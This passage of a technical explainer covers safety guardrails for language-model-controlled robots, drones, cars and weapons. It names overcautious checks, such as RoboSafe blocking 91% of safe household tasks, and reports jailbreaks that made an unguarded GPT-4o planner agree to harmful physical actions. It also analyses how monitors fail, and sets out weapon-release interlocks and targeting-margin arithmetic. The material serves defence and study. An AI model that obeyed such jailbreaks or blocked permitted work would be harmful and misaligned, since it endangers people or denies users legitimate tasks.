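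A vehicle can carry more than one of these mechanisms. Dunlap and colleagues propose a filter as the first response, since it disturbs the mission least. If the filter is not enough, a fault undermines it, or an operator wants to pause and investigate, a latched switch hands control to a trusted backup. The backup steers their docking spacecraft into an orbit around the target that it can follow indefinitely without using fuel. The last resort is the safe mode that many spacecraft already have, which points the solar panels towards the Sun and the antenna towards the Earth.

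## Checking plans from vision and language models

The guardrails described so far compare a command with a physical limit. A large language model may instead propose a sentence, a list of tasks or a route, and the meaning of that proposal can make it harmful even if no margin h(x) falls below zero. For example, a drone can respect its geofence and battery reserve for a whole flight while searching the wrong valley for a missing person, and a robot can enter an occupied bedroom slowly and without touching anything.

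*Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides robot safety into three kinds. Action safety means staying within the familiar physical limits, such as those on speed and force. Decision safety means choosing actions that suit their context, and human-centred safety means that people find the robot predictable and in line with what they wanted. Putting a soft toy on a hot stove is a bad decision even if the robot stays within its physical limits. A collision filter can't detect that kind of mistake, and a language model that can detect it is too slow to prevent a collision.

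General-purpose models can now control robots, so checking their plans is a practical problem. Some models plan by calling ready-made skills, such as moving to a place or grabbing an object. In *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025) used OpenAI's GPT-4o to plan for a wheeled robot, which completed all ten of the ordinary tasks they set it. Other models produce the robot's movements directly. Kim and colleagues list several of these "vision-language-action" models, including Google's Gemini Robotics, which developers made by further training a general model to generate control commands.

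A plan made of named skills gives a guardrail more information to check. The guardrail can detect a step such as "go to the bedroom" and flag it before the robot moves. If the model produces only movements, the guardrail has to infer their purpose from the original instruction, the camera images and the motion so far.

### One instruction, checked step by step

Suppose a drone looking for a lost child has photographed a red hat floating in a lake. The operator marks the east shore on a map and tells the system to search there and look in the boathouse. A language model proposes that a second drone fly to the south end of the shore at 15 metres per second, enter the boathouse, follow the shoreline north at 8 metres per second and 30 metres up, then fly home.

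The guardrail first translates the plan into a fixed set of permitted actions. This drone accepts five: fly to a point, follow a line, take a photograph, hold position and return home. "Enter the boathouse" matches none of them, so the parser rejects the plan and returns the reason to the model. The model then proposes photographing the inside through the open doors. The parser must not substitute a similar permitted action, because treating "enter" as "fly to" would send the drone through the doorway.

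Next, the guardrail tests whether the plan can start, using trusted measurements rather than the model's description of them. The battery sensor shows 26 minutes of charge. The 3-kilometre flight out takes 200 seconds, the photograph 60, the 4.8 kilometres of shoreline 600, and the 3.6-kilometre flight home 240. With 5 minutes in reserve for landing, the drone needs 23 minutes and 20 seconds, so the plan passes.

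A plan to search the west shore might pass the same test. *AuthGuard-R* (2026) therefore separates whether an action is safe from whether it falls within the mission the operator authorised. Here the guardrail can compare the route with the area marked on the map. If the operator had only spoken the instruction and the model had confused east with west, the guardrail would have no independent record to check the plan against.

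Some rules concern the order of events. Engineers can write these in temporal logic, which adds terms such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic. Seaplanes land in a cove at the north end of this shore, so the drone must stay out until the operator has approved the flight:

¬cove W approved

The symbol ¬ means "not", and W means that the left side must hold unless and until the right side becomes true. Software goes through the plan's actions in order and records whether approval has come. This plan reaches the cove without approval, so the guardrail cuts the last 800 metres from the route and asks the operator for approval.

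*RoboSafe* (2025) describes a guardrail for household robots that uses three kinds of rule about the order of actions. The first requires one action before another, as when a robot must take a fork out of a microwave before switching it on. The second requires an action to be followed by a later one, such as turning off a stove within a set number of steps. The third requires the second action to follow the first immediately.

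The fourth check covers the drone's physical movement. The autopilot turns the remaining plan into a timed path, and conventional software compares that path with the limits. The pines along the shore are 28 metres tall and the drone must clear them by 10 metres, so the guardrail raises the search height from 30 metres to 38. The drone must also now stop before the cove. With a delay of 0.4 seconds before braking at 5 metres per second squared, it needs 9.6 metres to stop from 8 metres per second. Allowing another 5 metres for position error means the search must end about 15 metres short of the boundary. The survey *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (2026) describes a stricter kind of check, which passes an action only if every state the vehicle could reach is within the safe bounds.

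The guardrail has to repeat all the checks on the edited plan because an edit can create a new problem. Here, cutting the cove created the need to stop. The guardrail then authorises the shortened search and leaves the decision about the cove to the operator. If approval arrives in time, the guardrail checks the extra stretch and the drone continues. Otherwise, the drone flies home. If the plan had sent the drone to the wrong shore, the guardrail would have rejected the whole plan, and the drone would have held its position while the model generated another.

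### Cognitive guardrails for a drone swarm

The red hat comes from a simulated search in *Cognitive Guardrails for Open-World Decision Making in Autonomous Drone Swarms* (Cleland-Huang, Alarcon Granadeno and colleagues, 2025). Their system, CAIRN, uses a language model to interpret clues that ordinary image recognition was not trained on. The guardrails mostly determine whether the drones may act on the interpretation alone or must refer it to a person.

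CAIRN keeps a probability for each of five search strategies, such as following trails or searching waterways. When a drone finds a clue, the software multiplies the probability of the strategy it supports by 1 + γ, then rescales all five so that they add up to 1. The strength of the clue is

γ = 0.5R + 0.25C + 0.25T

where R is the clue's relevance, C the confidence that the software has identified the object correctly, and T the confidence in what it implies for the search. The language model rates R and T as high, medium or low, which count as 0.8, 0.4 and 0.1. The red hat scored high on everything, so γ was 0.8.

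In one of the paper's examples, searching the region around the child's last known position has a probability of 65% and searching waterways has 12%. A clue as strong as the hat would raise waterways to about 20% and reduce the regional search to 59%. The regional search would still dominate, and a drone needs a person's approval to leave a dominant strategy. In the simulated search, the hat triggered an alert, the operator approved the change, and the drones found the child on the lakeshore.

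The rule is looser when no strategy dominates. If four strategies have probabilities between 21% and 23%, a drone may switch among them and only has to notify the operator. The drones therefore have the most freedom when the system is least certain. That makes sense if switching has little downside, since the strategies look about equally good, but it's also when an experienced rescuer's opinion would be most useful.

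Other checks cover factors that the probabilities leave out. A cost-benefit test lets a drone make a two-minute detour to inspect a red object in a tree. If a detour would use a lot of resources, the test sends it to a queue for approval. Separate language-model "advocates" check each plan for safety, ethical and regulatory problems. For example, if a plan crosses protected airspace to reach a capsized boat, the regulatory advocate may flag the violation while the ethical one approves the plan because it could save a life. If the conflict remains, a person decides. No plan may override the conventional safety envelope, which includes geofences, a minimum altitude and a battery reserve.

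The main weakness is that the language model supplies much of the evidence used to decide how far to trust it. Its two ratings carry three-quarters of the weight in γ. Cleland-Huang and colleagues show that a model's judgments can be inconsistent. They told a model that a missing cyclist rode a red bicycle and asked twice whether a damaged blue one was relevant. It answered yes once and no once.

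The evidence for CAIRN is also early. The researchers built test scenarios from seven profiles of lost people, 20 clues and three locations. They reported that the system behaved as expected but gave no error rates. The simulator left out collision avoidance. Each stage that used GPT-4o took 30 to 45 seconds, so the five reasoning stages would take roughly two and a half to four minutes. A drone flying at 15 metres per second would cover more than 2 kilometres in that time. Checks this slow can be used to choose where to search next, but only the safety envelope could react in time to stop a drone from hitting a tree.

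### Rules that a language model writes for each scene

RoboGuard, a guardrail by Ravichandran and colleagues, uses a language model for a narrower task. A designer writes a few general rules, such as not harming anyone, and a second language model determines what they require in the robot's current surroundings. This model receives the rules, a description of the robot and a map of nearby places and objects, but not the user's instruction, so a malicious user can't prompt it to make an exception.

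If the map shows a person in region 3, for example, the model might write a temporal-logic rule that the robot must never go to region 3. Conventional software then steps through the proposed plan and tests it against all such rules. If the plan breaks any of them, the software replaces it with one that satisfies them all; otherwise the plan goes ahead.

The researchers tested RoboGuard mainly with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's training to refuse harmful requests. The requests included blocking an emergency exit and knocking a shelf onto someone. The unguarded planner rejected nearly all of them when they were made plainly, but the strongest jailbreak made it comply 92.3% of the time in simulation. RoboGuard reduced that to 2.3%. On the real wheeled robot, the unguarded planner complied in all 35 attempts and the guarded one in none. With RoboGuard, the robot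 still completed all its safe tasks.

With no failures in 35 attempts, the true failure rate could still be up to about 8%, at 95% confidence. Even that limit assumes the attempts were independent, but these 35 were five rewordings of each of seven requests.

RoboGuard comes with a proof that the final plan always satisfies the rules the second model wrote. But those rules can be missing or wrong, which caused every failure in the tests. In some scenes, for instance, the model had to recognise that a hammer could be a weapon in order to write the right rules. When the model wrote the rules without first reasoning step by step, the failure rate in one set of tests rose from 4.3% to 12.8%.

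RoboGuard depends on its map as much as on its rules. In one test, a user told the robot to find a person and collide with them. The map was empty at first, so RoboGuard allowed the robot to explore. Once the robot detected someone, RoboGuard generated a new rule and blocked the approach. If the cameras had missed the person, RoboGuard would have had no rule to enforce.

### How later tests compared the guardrails

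*Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested six guardrails on the same simulated household robot, controlled by GPT-4o. The tests used 300 harmful instructions, each disguised by five kinds of jailbreak, and 300 safe ones. The table gives results for four of the guardrails, all using only text.

| Guardrail | What it checks | Harm caused by harmful instructions | False interventions on safe instructions |
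|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 47.7% | None |
| AgentSpec | Each action, against rules that people wrote | 35.6% | 3.4% |
| Llama Guard | The instruction, with a learned classifier | 20.1% | 2.7% |
| Llama Guard | The finished plan, with the same classifier | 21.2% | 21.7% |
| EMBGuard | The finished plan, with a learned classifier | 19.6% | 31.1% |
| RoboSafe | Each action, against conditions that a model writes | 5.8% | 91.0% |

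RoboSafe prevented the most harm, but the robot completed only 11% of its safe tasks, compared with 65% when it had no guardrail. RoboSafe's developers had reported 89% of safe tasks completed and only 4.8% of hazardous instructions carried out. Wang and colleagues attribute the false interventions to over-sensitive conditions, but that doesn't explain why the developers found so few. Different planners and settings may account for some of the gap. A designer shouldn't expect published results for such a guardrail to carry over to another robot.

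RoboGuard also did worse than in its own tests, with harm in 23.9% of cases, but the two figures measure different things. Ravichandran and colleagues counted unsafe plans that the robot executed, for seven kinds of behaviour. Wang and colleagues counted harmful results in the simulator across ten categories of household risk, including fire and poisoning.

The learned classifiers missed more harmful instructions when they were given a camera image as well as text. Llama Guard let through 44% of harmful instructions when it checked only the text of the plan, and 66% when it also had the image. Wang and colleagues suggest that a picture of an ordinary kitchen makes the classifier more likely to give a safe verdict. The checks also varied widely in speed. AgentSpec's fixed rules took almost no time, a single classifier took less than a second per task, and RoboSafe took 23 seconds.

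When harmful instructions are rare, even a low rate of false interventions can stop many more safe instructions than it prevents harms. Suppose that 10 in every 10,000 instructions are harmful. Based on the figures in the table, about five would cause harm without a guardrail, and about two would if Llama Guard checked each instruction. Llama Guard would also stop about 270 safe instructions, or nearly 100 for each harm it prevented. That may be acceptable if the system only asks the user to confirm each stopped instruction, but not if it abandons a flight.

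Harms that develop over several steps are harder still to prevent. In RoboSafe's own tests on long household tasks with rules about the order of steps, unguarded robots produced a safe plan 10% of the time. The guardrail raised this to 37%, so most plans still failed.

### Recovering instead of refusing

Most of these guardrails respond to danger by stopping the task, but a moving car needs another command to replace the refused one, as the drone approaching its geofence did. In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) therefore trained a guardrail, ReGuard, to detect unsafe actions and replace them with safe ones.

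ReGuard applies the idea of a safe set to a situation described in text. For each situation z, it estimates

V(z) = max over policies of ( min over time of ℓ )

Here ℓ is the distance to the nearest failure, which in the driving test is the closest obstacle or road edge. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. For each policy, the formula finds the shortest distance to failure the car would ever reach, then picks the policy for which that distance is greatest. If V is negative, the car will fail whatever it does. ReGuard estimates the corresponding value for each action the driving model proposes, before the car takes it, and replaces the action if failure would follow.

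Nobody can calculate V exactly for a text description, so the researchers trained a small language model with a billion parameters to approximate it by trial and error in a simulator. The model received the car's position and the distances to obstacles in words, and could steer left, steer right or go straight. When ReGuard drove the whole way, it reached the goal safely in 77.3% of runs. GPT-5 on its lowest reasoning setting did best among the general-purpose models that received only a prompt, at 39.5%. A version of the guardrail with direct access to the true positions reached 85.2%, so reading the scene as text lowered the success rate by only 7.9 percentage points.

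The researchers also built a monitor that predicted only whether the next action would cause a crash, and paired it with a good recovery policy. The pair barely improved on the unguarded driver because the monitor reacted when it was too late to steer away. ReGuard did better because its monitor and recovery policy were trained together, so it intervened while recovery was still possible.

ReGuard still isn't reliable enough to be the final check. When it drove, 18.8% of runs ended in failure. Its monitor also overestimated ReGuard's ability to recover, and rejected only 56% of the actions from which ReGuard would go on to fail. Training requires a simulator that reports realistic outcomes, and the definition of failure is fixed once training ends.

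The same approach can work when the model advises a person. In another test, ReGuard wrote warnings to a driver simulated by a language model whenever the driver was about to make a dangerous choice. The driver's success rate rose from 45% to 64%. ReGuard's prompt included the correct manoeuvre, so the test measured whether its warnings could persuade the driver rather than whether it could work out the manoeuvre.

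### Putting a physical check beneath a learned one

CAIRN, RoboGuard and ReGuard all use learned components to judge situations that nobody could list in advance. A fixed rule against putting forks in microwaves won't cover a metal-rimmed plate, but a language model may recognise the danger without being told about it. The survey of language-model robots describes systems in which one model plans, another adds safety steps and a third scores the result.

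*Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati, 2026) describes the trade-off that comes with this flexibility. A guardrail can cover a broad range of situations with weak enforcement, or a narrow range with strong enforcement. A learned checker has broad coverage but weak enforcement because its judgement comes from examples, and no finite set of examples shows that it will be right about a new scene. Adding a second learned checker helps less than it appears to. Kim and colleagues point out that models from different companies may share training data and design choices, and so make the same mistakes.

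The paper proposes two gates. A decision gate, which may be learned, rejects plans that make no sense or don't suit the situation. Below it, an action gate that nothing can bypass enforces physical limits on every command, whatever the decision gate has approved. This is a position paper with no experiments, but it includes an example of how the gates could work together.

A household robot is carrying a hot pan when a child walks towards its path. A learned monitor recognises the hazard and sets the action gate's minimum distance from the child to 1 metre, rather than the 0.3 metres that would be enough to avoid a collision. The action gate then slows the robot and steers it round the child to a counter further away. A simple rule against hot objects near children would make the robot freeze with the pan in its hand.

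If the monitor fails to recognise that the pan is hot, the action gate still keeps the robot 0.3 metres from the child. This prevents a collision, but hot oil might still hit the child. The physical check therefore only limits the harm a wrong judgement can cause. The designer should let the learned monitor widen the clearance but never reduce it below 0.3 metres, because otherwise a mistake by the monitor would weaken the action gate. The action gate also needs a reliable way to locate the child, which is the same difficulty that self-driving cars have with pedestrians.

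### NVIDIA's two driving stacks

NVIDIA sells driving software with a "dual-stack architecture", in which two systems run side by side. It lists the Mercedes-Benz CLA as the first car to use the software. One stack runs Alpamayo, a vision-language-action model that goes from camera images to a driving decision. The other is a "safety-certified perception and planning stack". NVIDIA also calls this second stack's perception "classical", but it may still include learned components. NVIDIA's safety report describes the older, modular approach to self-driving as using several neural networks for perception.

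NVIDIA says its Alpamayo 2 Super model outputs a trajectory, which is a path the car could follow next, and a written explanation of why it chose that path. Engineers can use the explanation to find whether an error began in perception, reasoning or the choice of action. The explanation can't replace a check on the trajectory, because the same model produces both.

NVIDIA says much less about how the system resolves disagreements between the stacks. Constellation Research's *A look at how Mercedes Benz, Nvidia collaborated on autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, listed a "policy and safety evaluator" among the parts of the system. NVIDIA's *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Safety* says that the company pairs Alpamayo with "independent safety checks", and an NVIDIA product page mentions runtime monitoring. According to the newsletter Turing Post,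 NVIDIA's Ali Kani described a parallel classical stack that provides redundancy and explicit guardrails. None of these accounts states what test a trajectory must pass, what makes the checks independent, or which stack drives after a trajectory fails.

The choice of test makes a large difference. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second towards a stopped lorry, and its brakes act 0.3 seconds after the command. The car needs 31 metres to stop if it brakes as hard as possible, at 8 metres per second squared, and 73 metres if it brakes comfortably, at 3 metres per second squared. An evaluator that intervenes only when hard braking is essential leaves the AI in control for about two seconds longer than one that requires a comfortable stop. The late evaluator would cause fewer false interventions, but if a wet road limited braking to 5 metres per second squared, the car would need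 46 metres and would hit the lorry.

The evaluator also needs a rule for when the stacks detect different things. If the classical stack detects an obstacle and Alpamayo doesn't, the obstacle may be a pedestrian or a patch of steam. Always acting on the classical stack's detections would be cautious but might cause needless braking in traffic. Letting Alpamayo override them would remove the protection when Alpamayo misses a real obstacle.

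For now, the driver provides another backup. Mercedes's driver-assistance system is at about Level 2 on the industry's scale of automation, so a person has to supervise it. NVIDIA's safety report says that software at this level must detect failures and return control to the driver, whereas at Levels 3 and 4 it must keep the car safe by itself. A good record on supervised drives would therefore reflect the drivers' corrections as well as the evaluator's.

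To separate the two, an assessor would need a record of each decision. The record that Or proposes for any robot or vehicle contains the proposed action, the estimated state of the world, the limits in force, the evidence, the decision and the fallback. For a car with two stacks, the record should also include both trajectories and whether the driver intervened. The assessor could then look for cases where the evaluator approved a trajectory but the driver had to brake.

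## Controlling weapon release

Unlike a blocked flight command, a blocked weapon release usually needs no replacement command, because the safe response is to hold fire. The exception is when a crew is under missile attack and holding fire may be fatal. Because a release is irreversible, most of the checking has to happen before the weapon leaves the aircraft, although some missiles accept new instructions in flight.

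### From detection to release

Suppose an uncrewed aircraft carries one guided missile. Its operator sends it to look for a mobile rocket launcher in an area of 10 by 6 kilometres between 14:00 and 14:40. The table shows one possible way to divide the work.

| Step | What the AI may propose | What must happen before the next step |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | An object at a given place and time | Software confirms that the sensor data are recent and that the object is inside the search area |
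| Identify | A label, such as "rocket launcher", and a confidence | Software compares the label with the permitted types and the position with a list of protected sites |
| Select | A ranking of the candidates | The operator picks one |
| Authorise | Nothing, though it can supply images | The operator signs a consent for that object, and software verifies the signature |
| Arm | A time to arm | Software confirms the mode, area and time |
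| Release | The moment to fire | Software repeats every check immediately before firing |
| Abort | An abort, at any time | Nothing, because the AI, the operator or the guardrail can each abort alone |

The operator's consent should specify one object, one weapon, an area and an expiry time. General permission to "engage launchers" would let the AI choose the target. If the aircraft loses sight of the object, the weapon controller should cancel the consent so that the operator has to look again. A launcher that drives behind a wood at 15 metres per second and stays hidden for a minute could reappear anywhere within 900 metres of where it disappeared, and the first vehicle to come out may be a different one.

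Software can check a signature or a clock exactly, but its check on a target's identity is weaker. If the AI reports a rocket launcher with 94% confidence and the threshold is 90%, the comparison is deterministic, but the 94% comes from a learned component and may be wrong.

### States, modes and deterministic checkpoints

The Department of Defense's *Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2021) contains the US military's advice on engineering such a chain. Its precepts are short safety rules for programme managers, operators and designers. They are recommendations, but a programme that departs from one should document its reasons and get them approved by the official responsible for accepting the risk.

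Many of the precepts concern states and modes. A state is a condition of the system, such as "weapons armed", and a mode is the kind of operation under way, such as maintenance or transit. Whether a state is safe depends on the mode. An armed weapon is unsafe in a depot but acceptable during an attack.

Designers can turn this into a list of combinations that the software must refuse. An aircraft with five modes (maintenance, transit, search, attack and return) and a missile with three states (safe, enabled and armed) has 15 combinations. If the missile may be safe in any mode, enabled only in search or attack, and armed only in attack, eight combinations are allowed and the software must refuse the other seven. Changes from one combination to another need rules too. The missile shouldn't go straight from safe to armed, and the aircraft shouldn't start its return with the missile still armed.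 Under other precepts, operators should energise weapons as late as possible and treat the vehicle as unsafe until they can verify that it is safe.

A controller that keeps learning in service can undermine this method by creating states that nobody listed. The guide therefore advises that engineers validate newly learned behaviour before it affects safety functions, and that the operator be able to switch learning off.

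The guide coined the term "deterministic checkpoint" for a point at which a "control entity" reviews what the AI plans to do next. A semi-autonomous weapon needs the control entity's approval to proceed, while a supervised autonomous weapon proceeds unless the control entity intervenes. The difference is greatest when the operator is busy or the link has failed, because without a response the semi-autonomous weapon stops and the supervised one continues.

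The control entity can be a person or software. The guide's example of software is the 2017 version of ASTM's scheme, with its safety monitor and recovery functions. The precept on firing allows release with human consent, or with the control entity's consent under criteria that the operator set or verified. Software can therefore give the final approval, possibly hours after the operator set or verified the criteria. Another precept restricts the AI to targets that an authorised person has predefined. That could mean one particular vehicle or every vehicle of a type, and the second reading leaves the AI far more to decide.

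### Interlocks, boundaries and abort

An arming interlock keeps a weapon from arming until certain conditions hold. The aircraft's missile could have two switches in its firing circuit that the AI cannot close. The operator's signed consent closes one, and the weapon controller closes the other after checking the mode, area and time.

Suppose each switch has a fault that wrongly closes it on one flight in 10,000. If the faults are independent, both switches wrongly close on one flight in 100 million. If 1% of the faults that close the first switch also close the second, both close on about one flight in a million, which is a hundred times as often. This is why the guide asks designers to minimise common-cause failures, and it is one reason to put the switches on separate hardware.

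Requiring two enabling actions protects well against an accidental release but may add little protection against a wrong target. If two officers approve the same image with the same wrong label, one error has produced both approvals. An independent check of the target's identity needs a different source, such as another sensor or a person who can see the target directly.

The limits on area and time have to apply to the impact as well as the launch. If the missile takes 20 seconds to arrive, the last permitted release before 14:40 is at 14:39:40. The boundary needs a margin, too. Suppose that fragments are dangerous out to 150 metres, the guidance error is 5 metres, and the missile will follow a launcher that can drive at 15 metres per second. Then

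margin = r + e + vt = 150 + 5 + 15 × 20 = 455 metres

where r is the danger radius, e the guidance error, v the target's speed and t the flight time. The controller should refuse to fire at a launcher 400 metres inside the boundary, even though the launcher is in the permitted area when the aircraft would fire.

A missile that can turn away in flight needs less margin. If it can divert to empty ground until 5 seconds before impact, only the launcher's movement in those last 5 seconds counts, and the margin falls to 230 metres.

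The operator may be too slow to use the abort function. Suppose a weapon flies for 20 seconds and can turn away only in the first 15. Video takes 1 second to reach the operator, who needs 5 seconds to recognise a problem and decide to abort, and the command takes 1 second to get back. The operator can then save only people who come into view in the first 8 seconds. The precepts call for an abort function that puts the system into a safe state, but qualify the operator's ability to abort a mission with "if appropriate and feasible".

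When the link fails, the timers described earlier can bring the aircraft home, but the weapon needs its own rule. The guide calls for a safe state chosen in advance. The strictest rule would cancel every consent and disarm the missile at once, but an opponent could then stop any attack by jamming the link. A looser rule would keep an existing consent valid until it expires, so the aircraft could finish an approved attack but not begin another. But the operator could no longer call off the approved attack if a bus drove up. Under either rule, the missile has to be safe before the aircraft lands, since an armed missile would endanger the ground crew.

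### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) is binding policy within the department. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and engage targets without further intervention after activation. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but a type of tank does not.

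A military can own a weapon capable of attacking without an operator's decision and still use it only with one. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* gives the example of Anduril's Altius drones, which can carry out a whole attack themselves. According to a 2023 interview with Anduril's chief executive, the operator still decides whether to strike. To someone assessing this guardrail, it matters whether an interlock in the firing circuit enforces the restriction or a unit could remove it by changing a setting.

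#### Human judgement

The directive requires designers to ensure that a weapon's commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" to its use, but it doesn't define "appropriate". Just Security reports that American diplomats said in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate because the right level depends on the circumstances. Engineers can't test software directly against such a phrase, so they have to turn it into narrower requirements, such as what the operator sees before consenting and how long that consent lasts.

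The directive does not require a person to approve each shot. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* explained that the 2012 edition neither banned autonomous weapons nor required a "human in the loop", and the same is true of the 2023 edition. The confusion has persisted inside the Pentagon, where a Defense Department official quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* cites the directive to support the view that a human operator "has always been in the loop". That may describe how American forces operate, but the directive does not require it.

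#### Failure behaviour and testing

The rule on failure is more precise and requires a weapon to complete an engagement within the time, area and other limits that its commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must end the engagement or get further input from the operator before continuing. The boundary and expiry checks on the example aircraft would meet much of this requirement.

The 2012 edition also barred semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms from selecting new targets after losing contact. The 2023 edition has no separate rule for lost communications, although it lists jamming and degraded communications among the causes of failure. A semi-autonomous weapon still may not choose a new target, because by definition it attacks only what the operator selected. The designer of an autonomous weapon has to work out from the general rule what the weapon should do when it loses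 contact.

Programmes must test weapons in realistic conditions against an adversary who adapts, and look for unexpected behaviour. Any software change after the first operational tests requires further testing to confirm that it hasn't weakened critical safety features. Before fielding a weapon, the programme must also show that it can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. The directive aims to reduce unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives" rather than eliminate them, and it sets no numerical limit.

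Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and a slightly different group of three must approve it again before fielding. A retrained model may need both reviews again if its algorithms, targets or environment differ substantially from the approved version. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, as are several kinds of supervised weapon that defend bases, ships or vehicles by targeting equipment rather than people. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review for urgent military need. Human Rights Watch (2023) urged the Department of Defense to limit such waivers and make the reviews transparent. It also objected that the directive doesn't cover the CIA, which has also used armed drones.

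#### Revision, and the British approach

In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The deadline passed in early September, but news coverage up to early December contains no report of a new edition, so the 2023 edition appears to be still in force.

Congress may put some of the requirements into law. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a committee's draft defence bill. The bill would require ways for operators to intervene or terminate, fail-safe mechanisms for manual control, and records of the data and logic behind target selection. A central repository would collect failures and near misses. The Pentagon's operational testing office would evaluate these weapons, but the department has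 proposed cutting the office's budget by two-thirds.

Britain's 2022 policy on defence AI calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. People may provide it by supervising the weapon in real time or by setting its operating limits beforehand. The British phrase is about as open to interpretation as the American one, but the policy is clearer that limits set in advance can count as human control. A designer following the policy would have to show that the limits are tight enough for whoever set them to foresee what the weapon will attack.

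### When every check passes and the target is wrong

Suppose the example aircraft has labelled a lorry carrying a crane as a rocket launcher. The operator looks at the image, agrees with the label and signs the consent. The lorry is inside the area, the time is 14:20, and the missile is armed in the correct mode. The guardrail's checks all pass, so it allows the release, and the missile hits the lorry it was aimed at.

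#### The Patriot shootdowns

In March 2003, an American Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to Kuwait from Iraq, killing both crew members. The British board of inquiry found that the system had used the jet's flight path to classify it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The criteria for this classification were very broad because they had to cover many such missiles worldwide. The jet did not reply to the battery's electronic query for friendly aircraft, probably because of a fault on the Tornado. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide, believed they were under attack and fired. The board concluded that if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the jet as its path changed.

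People decided to fire, and the track met the programmed criteria. Identification failed, and every later step relied on its result.

In April, Patriot missiles killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18 after the system reported a ballistic missile. According to later accounts, an officer ordered the launchers to "ready" while a battery was in automatic mode, and the battery fired without a separate command. The system had misidentified the jet, but its states and modes were also at fault, because an order that looked like preparation was enough to release the missiles.

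The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later counted nine ballistic missile engagements in a campaign with about 41,000 coalition aircraft sorties. With so many friendly flights, even a rare error matters. If the system misclassified one sortie in 10,000 as a missile, it would report about four false missiles along with the nine real ones.

The same limit applies when the error is in a database. NOTUS reports that early in the war in Iran, the United States mistakenly struck a girls' school labelled as a military facility, reportedly because the data were out of date. A guardrail that checked the coordinates against a list of approved targets would have allowed the strike.

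#### The strike at Zaporizhzhia

A strike that the New York Times reported in August 2026 is harder to classify. On 6 July, a Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three people. The newspaper's account relies on Ukrainian military officials, drone experts and specialists who examined the wreckage, according to The Insider's summary, *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026). *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026) reports that the drone contained an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer that can run AI models. Investigators also found unencrypted object-recognition software that they could still read.

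These findings are good evidence that the drone carried equipment for recognising objects by itself. The claims that it chose a target that day, and that it chose the wrong one, are inferences. Katola's title describes the drone as choosing its own target, and Ruberry (2026) makes the broader claim of full autonomy in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*. But according to The Insider, operators had directed the aircraft, so it cannot have been autonomous for the whole mission. CNN Brasil's *Drone russo guiado por IA mata três civis em ataque na Ucrânia* (2026) reports that the drone hit a wall and exploded before it reached its target, so the deaths may have resulted from a collision on the way, whatever the software had selected.

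Readable code can show which kinds of object the software was built to find, but investigators would need a record of its detections during the flight to establish what it selected on 6 July. The Senate draft would require similar records for American weapons. The officials are also from one side of the war.

If the drone did hit a wall on the way, an arming interlock might have reduced the harm by keeping the warhead unarmed until the final approach to an approved target. But a guardrail enforces the limits its owner sets, and a force willing to fly an armed experimental drone into a city can set limits that permit the flight.

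### Whether a weapon may select its own targets

The military case for letting weapons select targets onboard is based on jamming and speed. A drone that needs an operator's consent for each target can do little once an opponent has jammed its link. Just Security cites the Russian V2U, which can reportedly select and attack targets without radio contact. Speed is the older reason. A missile 20 kilometres away and approaching at 700 metres per second arrives in less than 29 seconds, and ten arriving together leave an operator less than 3 seconds for each.

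An operator can choose a target while the link works and let the weapon finish the attack without it, so jamming alone doesn't always require the weapon to select targets. In Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's June 2025 attack on Russian airfields, operators selected the final targets on their screens, and the drones could adjust their flight paths if they lost the signal.

This works less well when the targets move. Just Security describes a drone swarm sent to attack a tank formation that reconnaissance found 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered. At 10 metres per second, each could have moved up to 12 kilometres, which puts it anywhere in a circle of about 450 square kilometres. A tank the swarm finds there may not belong to the formation the commander approved. A guardrail could confine the swarm to a smaller area, but it could not identify the original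 tanks unless something had tracked them throughout.

Preset bounds work best where a trusted sensor can measure what makes an object a target. A radar can detect an object closing on a ship at 700 metres per second, and very few civilian or friendly objects do that. The Tornado shows that such criteria still have to be narrow. On a road, a bus and a rocket launcher may be moving at the same speed, so the weapon has to rely on a label from a trained model. If an area contains 3 launchers and 200 civilian lorries, and the model finds every launcher but mislabels 1% of the lorries, two of the five vehicles it reports as launchers are lorries. The guardrail can limit how many missiles the aircraft fires, but it can't correct the labels. A person can reduce the risk much more by choosing an area with almost no civilian traffic before launch.

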